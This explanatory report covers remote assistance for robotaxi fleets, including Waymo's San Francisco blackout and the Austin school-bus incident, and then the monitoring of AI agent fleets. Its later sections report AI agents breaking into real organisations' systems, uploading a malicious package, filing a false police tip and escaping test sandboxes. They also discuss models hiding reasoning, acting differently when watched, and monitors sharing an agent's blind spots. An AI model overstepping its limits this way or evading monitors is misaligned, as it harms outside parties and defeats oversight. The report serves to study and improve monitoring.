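| Waymo | Yes | No, with one possible exception | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
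| Zoox | Yes | No | United States |

Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's possible exception is a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to a freeway shoulder. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. No Chinese operator was among the seven companies.

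None of the companies reported that a person continuously watches each driverless vehicle. Zoox came closest. It wrote that its staff monitor the fleet, but they too give guidance only on request. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

Cost is one reason to have vehicles request help instead of having staff watch them continuously. With one person watching each vehicle, the example fleet would need 7,500 eight-hour shifts a day. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of that size, or about 210 shifts a day. Having each person watch several vehicles would save money, but *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes, citing earlier research, that people tire and cannot concentrate on many robots at once. However, staff who rely on requests don't hear about dangers the vehicle hasn't recognised, as with the Waymo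 cars that drove into construction zones.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out. A simple estimate, from the early 2000s, needs only two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works well by itself before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends on it:

fan-out = 1 + (neglect time / interaction time)

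If a delivery robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after eleven of them by helping each in turn.

Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. No company has published how long a request takes. If it takes 30 seconds, an agent can keep up with 43 vehicles as long as each drives for at least 21 minutes between requests. If each drives for an hour between requests, an agent can keep up with 121.

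The estimate assumes that the vehicles take turns. Real requests arrive irregularly, so sometimes two vehicles need the same person and one has to wait. Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles sends a request every 30 minutes on average, or 100 a minute across the fleet, and that requests arrive independently. If each agent handled only their own 43 vehicles, then by standard queueing formulas 71% of requests would have to wait, and those would wait an average of 1 minute 45 seconds. If all 70 agents shared one queue, only about one request in 200 would have to wait, and then for a second or two.

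Waymo uses a shared pool of agents, though it assigns each request only to an agent with the right certification. A company with 43 vehicles and one agent would not have the advantage of a shared pool.

The advantage disappears when many vehicles need help for the same reason. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If a shared cause raises demand to 1,000 a minute, the backlog grows by 860 a minute. At that rate, all 3,000 vehicles would be waiting after three and a half minutes, and the last in line would wait another 21 minutes for an answer. In practice the backlog would grow more slowly towards the end, because a waiting car usually has no reason to send a second request.

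Both the 30 seconds and the 1,000 requests are assumptions. Waymo wrote that an interaction typically lasts seconds, so 30 seconds may be too long. At ten seconds per request, the agents could answer 420 a minute, and the backlog would still grow by 580.

The harm from a backlog depends on the fleet. A warehouse robot that waits ten minutes in an aisle mostly delays its owner's work, but a robotaxi may be blocking an ambulance, and a drone may run out of battery.

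### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new and its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

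Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's utilities commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

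Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the state's definition of a stoppage. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

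*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for most of the total call time, including most of one 53-minute call. As in Wuhan three months later, people had trouble reaching the company when they most needed it.

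Waymo has not published enough to explain why its agents were overwhelmed. For 829 cars to overwhelm 70 agents who take 30 seconds per request, each car would have to send a request about every six minutes. Yet the cars crossed an average of only eight or nine dark signals each in the whole day. Perhaps the crossings bunched together in the early evening, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds. It is also possible that only some agents could handle this kind of request, that cars sent several requests at one signal, or that fewer people were on duty in December than in February.

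Soon after the event, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated that another possible cause was a poor system for ranking, queueing and assigning requests. He has seen such systems at companies in the industry, and they can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. This would help to explain why a fairly modest number of crossings had such a large effect. He also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, or received advice and rejected it. Other experts also suspected a loss of mobile service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A loss of service across the whole area now seems unlikely because the surge that Waymo describes could happen only if many requests reached its staff.

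### Waiting in the road

Waymo wrote to Markey that a car that cannot reach the remote staff can keep driving by itself and find a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, the connection apparently worked but the staff answered late. According to the company's filing, a car that has requested confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent handles the request.

A time limit would cover both cases. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A car at a dark junction could similarly cross when the way is clear and then park, but if it is unsure whether it can cross, it may have no safe way to leave the lane.

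Smith argues that the industry's definitions are part of the problem. The standard for automated driving requires a level 4 system to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, but it sets no minimum for how safe that condition has to be. Smith has pushed for such a minimum for years. He writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably better classified as level 3, the level for systems that still need a person to take over. Under that reading, a company could not count a car standing in a junction as safely stopped.

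### More staff, fewer requests or fewer cars

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. In his view, the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He believed the cars' software had not failed.

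An earlier suspension might have spared the ambulance, which set out at 5:14 p.m., but it would not have solved everything. According to SFMTA, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get past the dark signals to reach a depot. To benefit fully, Waymo would have had to start clearing the area in the afternoon, when by its own account the cars were handling conditions well.

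Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA, disputed that the blackout was unusual, saying "California loses power all the time." In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want operators to meet further permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman thinks regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply.

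Backup staff are expensive if they have to handle the whole surge in requests. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests a minute would keep 500 agents busy, seven times as many as Waymo has on duty. A company could train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would have to start within minutes.

Reducing the number of cars on the road is cheaper. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time. When they have too much to do, it can move work to another centre, call in more people or make fewer robotaxis available. This works well when demand for staff help builds up over an hour, but less well when it jumps suddenly, for example because every traffic light in a district fails at once.

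Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also trained more hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing the most urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although a worldwide average can be calculated from figures it had published two weeks earlier.

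The new measures should help with the next blackout. They would help less in a flood or an earthquake, where each car may face a different obstacle and no single piece of context can resolve all the requests.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released them in March.

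The car's first reaction was correct, and the human answer made it worse. The companies all told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the letters, his office concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim.

The claim probably holds for some kinds of advice and not for others. A vehicle can reject a path that leads into an obstacle much more easily than it can reject a false answer to its own question. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car could see the cyclist, so it had its own evidence against the advice. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors had detected, and it had no independent way to check the answer.

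Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus that morning, one of them right behind the Waymo car. But a remote agent's mistakes matter differently, because the same few dozen people answer questions from the whole fleet. If they answer 100 requests a minute and get one in 10,000 wrong, the fleet receives about 14 wrong answers a day. Most would be harmless, such as a mistake about whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

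An operator could require two people to agree before a car drives past a possible school bus, but let one person decide to keep it stopped. If 2,000 school bus encounters a week led to a request and each second opinion took 30 seconds, the extra work would be about 17 hours a week, which is very little for a staff of that size. However, two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake, and a second opinion would be hard to get quickly when the queue is long.

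Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. The company needs fast answers to keep the queue short, but an agent under pressure to answer within seconds may look less carefully. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include how long the agent in Michigan took or how many requests were waiting.

### What the companies disclosed to Markey

Markey's office also asked about latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote staff. The answers, in milliseconds one way, vary widely:

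| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to staff, 80 back | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 25 mph travels more than three metres in that time. Tesla is the only one of the seven that reported driving cars remotely, and it did not give its latency. Its 10 mph limit reduces the danger, since a car at that speed travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

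Latency matters much less for remote assistance, because the vehicle often stands still while it waits and the person needs several seconds to look at the images and answer. The office is especially critical of Waymo's staff in the Philippines, whose messages take 100 milliseconds longer than those of its US staff. That extra delay is small compared with the time a person takes to answer or the stops of two minutes or more in San Francisco. The office's point about qualifications is stronger. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, so they depend on the company's training to learn American road rules. However, the agent in the Austin case worked in Michigan.

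All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would be misleading because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It added that requests per mile have fallen substantially as the software has improved. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has gone up or down.

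The published figures put only a loose limit on Waymo's request rate. If all 70 agents answered 30-second requests around the clock, they would answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate must be lower, but the figures are consistent with both one request per ten miles and one per thousand. At one per ten miles, the agents would be busy less than a third of the time on average. Regulators need the request rate and the handling time to work out how large a surge the staff could absorb.

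Waymo was at first just as reluctant to publish the number of stops during the blackout. At a hearing on January 9, its representative declined to give the figure, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released it voluntarily three weeks later.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for latency and for remote staff's locations and qualifications, and would require companies to report on their operations. The announcement did not list the minimum staffing for emergencies that Cummings wants.

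### Deciding whom to help first

When requests outnumber staff, the order in which staff handle them affects how long urgent requests wait. Suppose 300 cars are waiting and 20 of them are blocking junctions. If 70 agents take the cars in random order, a blocking car waits about a minute on average. If the agents take the blocking cars first, they can start on all 20 within about ten seconds, and the other cars wait only slightly longer.

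Roboticists have studied the general problem under the name of supervisor allocation. Hoque and colleagues set out to measure how well a fleet uses its people while the robots are still learning from them. Their measure, return on human effort, is essentially:

ROHE = (*M*/*N*) × *R* / (1 + *H*)

*M* is the number of people, *N* the number of robots, *R* the number of tasks the robots complete, and *H* the time people spend helping, in hundreds of time steps. If ten people spend 50,000 time steps helping 100 robots, and the robots complete 5,000 tasks in total, the ROHE is about 1. If the robots complete the same number of tasks with half the help, the ROHE is about 2.

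Fleet-DAgger, the method that Hoque and colleagues propose, works like this:

1. At each step, a program gives every robot a priority score.
2. Anyone who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't jump back and forth.
3. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping.
4. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if people are free.
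5. The robots' shared control program learns from what the people did.

The best-performing version ranks stuck robots first, uncertain robots second, and robots that are likely to get stuck soon last. A robot is uncertain when several neural networks trained on different parts of the data output conflicting actions.

The team tested this in simulation with 100 robots and ten simulated supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The new version completed each task more often than the alternatives did, and its ROHE was up to 8.8 times as high. It had only a small advantage in a test with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping them. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, which can make a robot look uncertain when it doesn't need help.

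This approach would need changes for robotaxis. Early in training, the program deliberately leaves stuck robots idle so that people can teach the others. That makes sense in a laboratory, but not when the stuck robot is blocking a fire engine. ROHE is based on completed tasks and human time, and does not include the harm a waiting robot does to others.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, allow for supervisors who do the same task in different ways. They again simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors, and in a block-pushing test with four real arms their method had 4.5 times the ROHE of the alternatives. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, focus on when to call a person. Their system predicts what a robot's cameras will see next and alerts a person if the predicted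 scene resembles past failures or looks unfamiliar. As the robots improve, it adjusts its threshold and alerts people less often. With people stepping in when alerted, the robots completed more than 95% of their tasks on average.

None of the three studies tested its method under correlated demand. All of them model the robots as independent, so no single event in the simulations can disrupt many robots at once. The closest case is the start of training in the Fleet-DAgger simulations, when 100 robots share the same poor control program and many can fail within a short time. Hoque and colleagues also assume that people can switch between robots instantly, with full awareness of each new situation. They cite a 2019 queueing paper on staffing a service whose customers arrive in batches, a situation much closer to a blackout, but they do not include batches in their experiments.

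Researchers could easily add a better test to such a simulation by changing the surroundings of half the robots in the same step. They could then report the longest wait and the number of robots blocked by others, as well as the ROHE. Scores based on uncertainty would probably do badly on this test, because in a blackout every car at a dark signal has the same source of uncertainty and gets a similar score. To rank the cars, the program would need data on where each one is and what is behind it.

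In a blackout, though, ranking the cars is less useful than answering their requests together. Hundreds of requests about dark signals raise the same question, and Waymo's new system for marking a region lets staff handle much of the work once instead of car by car. A mistake that would have affected one car can then affect every car in the region, so an operator might want a second person to confirm the answer, as with a command to the whole fleet.

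## Monitoring large numbers of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents can store almost everything they do, which no robotaxi company can do for its vehicles. An agent works in text, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. Most current models also write out their reasoning in what researchers call a chain of thought. The record of a 100,000-word session, meaning one agent's work on one task, takes up about 0.6 megabytes. Ten million such sessions fill 6 terabytes, half of what one vehicle in the example fleet records in a day.

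Fleets of agents can also grow much faster than fleets of robots. An operator can start 10,000 copies of an agent within seconds but cannot add reviewers that fast. Together, the copies accumulate more than a year of operation in an hour.

Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car, because an agent that waits for an answer doesn't block a road. A monitor can therefore interrupt an agent on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent also needs a way to stop itself. During a test in January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's later assessment of four such break-ins.

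Unlike a robotaxi, which endangers the people near it, an agent with an internet connection can act on outside systems anywhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes another of these tests, in which an Anthropic research model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others.

Copies of one AI model have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, so they still share weaknesses, just as cars with the same software release do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment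 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently, because a model's output is partly random. A single run of this test would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, while ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the fault. At the same rate, 10,000 copies with the same task and access would have overstepped about 2,100 times.

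Investigators can use the randomness to learn more from an incident by restarting the model from a chosen point in the record and seeing what it does this time. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets eventually recognised that it had broken into a real company's system, and it stopped. When Anthropic reran the session from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance in the original session.

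### From ten million sessions to 200

Nobody can read ten million sessions, so operators pass them through a cascade of increasingly expensive checks:

1. Software outside the agent's control records every command, result and piece of written reasoning, along with the release and the account that started the task. Tamper-evident logging can show later whether anyone has edited the record.
2. A cheap classifier, which may be a small model or a set of rules, scores every session and flags the suspicious ones.
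3. A stronger model reads the flagged sessions in full, dismisses most of them and explains its concern about the rest.
4. People read what remains and decide what to do.

Suppose that 100 of the ten million sessions contain a serious violation. The classifier catches 90% of them, and the stronger model recognises 80% of those it receives:

| Check | Sessions examined | Violations among them | Violations lost |
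|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 10,000,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 10,000 | 90 | 18 |
| People | 200 | 72 | Depends on the reviewers |

Reviewing the 200 sessions at ten minutes each takes a manageable 33 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for all 10,000 flags. More than a third of the 200 sessions contain real violations, so reviewers have less reason to stop paying attention. But the two automatic checks together miss 28% of the violations, and no reviewer sees those. In this example, the operator gains more by improving the stronger model than the classifier. Raising the stronger model's detection rate from 80% to 90% catches nine more violations, while raising the classifier's from 90% to 95% catches four more.

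Anthropic ran a cascade like this on roughly 481 million transcripts in August, after it had found the January break-in. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the designers knew what those four looked like, and a search that misses half of all break-ins would still find all four about 6% of the time.

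A cascade can fail because transcripts never reach the classifier. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, but its list left out a set of sessions that also had internet access, including the January break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure in ordinary conversations. Until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts survived, but no flags reached a reviewer. An operator could catch this kind of failure by regularly sending a planted violation through every channel and checking that it triggers an alarm.

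How long a check takes also limits what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes offline monitoring from blocking measures such as classifiers and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. A review that ends with a human check may take hours or days, so it can lead to a better release but can't prevent a command that the agent carries out in the next second.

### Patterns that no single session shows

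If 5,000 sessions each post one review of the same hotel, somebody is running a fraud. A cascade that checks sessions one at a time may pass all of them, because an agent that posts one hotel review has probably done nothing wrong.

In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, an early system for finding such patterns. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. That autumn, Clio had helped expose a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

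In 2025 Anthropic described a related method for monitoring agents that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. The method summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. This lets a reviewer recognise activity such as a click farm, where each click is harmless and the fraud is visible only from the number of clicks.

The same approach can reveal a shared fault. In the spring of 2026, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. A reviewer who read the runs separately might see four bad decisions by an agent, but comparing them points to one cause. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website.

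Grouping is poor at finding rare events. Clio discards groups with too few users to protect privacy, so a single break-in would not appear in its results. A summary can also leave out the one command that mattered. Operators therefore need the cascade as well as grouping. Large groups often have innocent explanations, such as a business running the same task for every customer, so someone still has to check who is behind them.

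### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic published enough dates to work out some of the detection delays, the time between a fault's first effect and the moment someone responsible learned of it:

| Incident | First effect | Anthropic found it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
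| Earliest of three later break-ins | April | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

In a routine exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form with a false tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for the prohibited actions might well have passed this session.

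Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, nine days after finding it and 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the police department's spam filter caught it before it reached a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases, some on other government websites, and reports that their real-world impact was minimal.

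Anthropic found the break-ins late, although they were not hard to find. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records, and it found three break-ins within a day. It could probably have found the earliest one in April by running the same search every night. Live monitoring could have caught the break-ins while they were still in progress, since the sessions lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

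OpenAI's delays are harder to measure. On September 16 it disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. That description doesn't separate the delay in discovering the incidents from the delay in disclosing them. The difference matters because a company that finds a fault at once can correct it, even if it doesn't publish it for three months.

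AISI was quicker to report its July incident, publishing an account on August 4, at most five weeks after it happened. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

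All of these figures probably understate the typical delay, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Most of the cases with known dates also come from tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weaker evidence about agents that customers use.

### Linking an action to its operator

The victims of an AI agent may not notice what it has done, whereas people can see a robotaxi stopped in a junction and read its operator's name on the door. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the break-in.

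Even when outsiders notice a problem, they may not know whom to contact. In one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed and run it. PyPI had detected the problem long before Anthropic did, but the model had opened its account with a disposable email address, which was unlikely to lead anyone to Anthropic.

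An agent identifier is meant to let outside systems trace an agent's requests to its operator. The operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. It signs each request the agent sends to an outside system with the secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature against the public key. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way since 2025. If the request also carries a random session number, a police department or a software registry can report that number to the operator, who can find the session in minutes. Only the operator can link the number to a customer, so websites don't learn who set the task.

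Shared trace formats make it possible to follow a task across several systems. In the Trace Context standard from W3C, the web's main standards body, every request carries one number for the whole task and another for the step that sent it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, adds common names for details such as the model, the agent and the tool the agent used. Suppose a travel company's agent asks an airline's agent to change a booking, and the airline's agent cancels it instead. If both companies log the task number, they can match their records and see which agent made the mistake.

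The agents that most need identifiers may not carry them. An agent that breaks into another company's server and works from there sends unsigned requests. The operator can reduce this risk by having its network sign all outgoing traffic and block everything else, so that the agent can't opt out. A missing signature proves nothing, since most web traffic is unsigned. Identifiers would therefore help most with accidents like the false tip, where the agent used an ordinary form over an ordinary connection.

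### What makes agents harder to monitor

Most monitoring of agents uses one AI model to read what another has done and written. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

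Monitors rely, for example, on models having to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute tested this with mathematics. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often this happens in real use.

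In another test, the monitor had access only to an agent's actions. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the least protected of several simulated sandboxes undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. But the model refused the task in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

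Tests may be becoming less informative. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. If agents behave differently in tests, an operator can't assume that the catch rates it measured will hold in service. If the stronger model in the cascade above caught 60% of violations instead of 80%, the total loss would rise from 28% to 46%.

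The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. An earlier report from May, summarised in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on interviews with 25 experts and found that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. Another of the report's points, that agents currently store memories and communicate with one another in text, may matter as much for fleets (Taylor 2026, *Loss of Oversight*). If agents switch to formats that people can't read, operators will lose much of their view of how agents work together.

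### When the monitor and the agent are the same model

Developers often use their own models as monitors. One objection is that a monitor built on the same model as the agent will make the same mistakes. If Claude mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, another copy of Claude monitoring it may do the same.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught three of the break-ins. One type of monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The monitors for laboratory robots had a similar problem, since when one of a model's three answers was wrong, the others tended to be wrong too.

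However, the PyPI case also provides some of the best evidence against the objection. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands one at a time, without the rest of the session. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to conclude that the system was real. They had the same weights as the agent, so its error must have depended heavily on what it had already read and written. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in simulations of the AISI incident. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

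A second copy can therefore be a useful monitor if it sees different material or answers a different question. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Using another company's model is a reasonable extra precaution, but it may help less than hoped, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other providers' models, though Mythos 5's were the most extreme.

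The effect of a shared blind spot depends on how the operator combines the checks. Suppose two monitors each examine every session, either can raise the alarm, and they miss 10% and 20% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of violations escape both. If the better monitor misses only cases that the other also misses, 10% escape, five times as many. In a cascade, where a session reaches a person only if both monitors flag it, shared mistakes reduce the total missed. The same two monitors in sequence miss 28% of violations if their mistakes are independent and 20% if they overlap completely. An operator that wants a second model to catch what the first misses should therefore have it check every session and raise alarms on its own, at least for the most serious violations, even though this costs more.

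A check that doesn't use a model is the least likely to miss the same things a model misses. In the four break-ins, the test machines were supposed to have no internet connection. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one contacted a public internet address would have worked however the agent interpreted its surroundings.

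## Incident reporting, regulators and outside observers

A fleet's operator holds nearly all the evidence about it. The operator's servers store the recordings, the mileage, each vehicle's software version and the questions to remote staff, and its employees decide which events to examine more closely. A regulator or school district that wants to check the fleet must get this evidence from the company or collect some of its own.

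Outsiders have four main sources of information about a fleet. Operators must file incident reports soon after certain events, usually crashes. They also file periodic performance reports, which give totals such as miles driven, whether or not anything went wrong. Regulators can demand particular records during an investigation. The fourth source is sensors that the operator doesn't own, such as the cameras on a school bus. These matter most when the operator has missed an event and so can't report it.

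### The cameras on Austin's school buses

The school bus that a Waymo car passed in Austin on January 12, 2026 had several outside cameras, including stop-arm cameras, which capture images of vehicles that fail to stop while the bus's stop arms are out. NTSB used video evidence to reconstruct the order of events. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed the Waymo car on its right. The Waymo car drove on only after the remote agent answered wrongly, and another car followed it.

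By November 24, 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. Topka asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later.

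Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, dated between September 25 and November 14, while the Austin district documented 19 cases. The two figures measure different things, since a district can document a case without anyone issuing a citation. Even if all 12 citations were for cases in Austin, they would leave out at least seven of the district's cases, so an outsider who relied on them would have underestimated the problem in that city by more than a third.

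Stop-arm cameras cover only the area around the buses that carry them, so they don't show how Waymo cars treat a crossing guard two streets away. They also can't show why a car moved. On January 12 they could film a car that waited and then drove off, but not the question it had sent to Michigan or the answer "No". They don't record which software release a car was running, which an investigator needs to know to judge a fix. Because the cameras pick out violators, their images don't show how many Waymo cars stopped correctly.

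The cameras also film human drivers, who accounted for five of the six violations that morning. If the district had a count of all the robotaxis and other cars that met a stopped bus, it could compare the two groups' violation rates at the same stops and times of day, which would be fairer than most comparisons.

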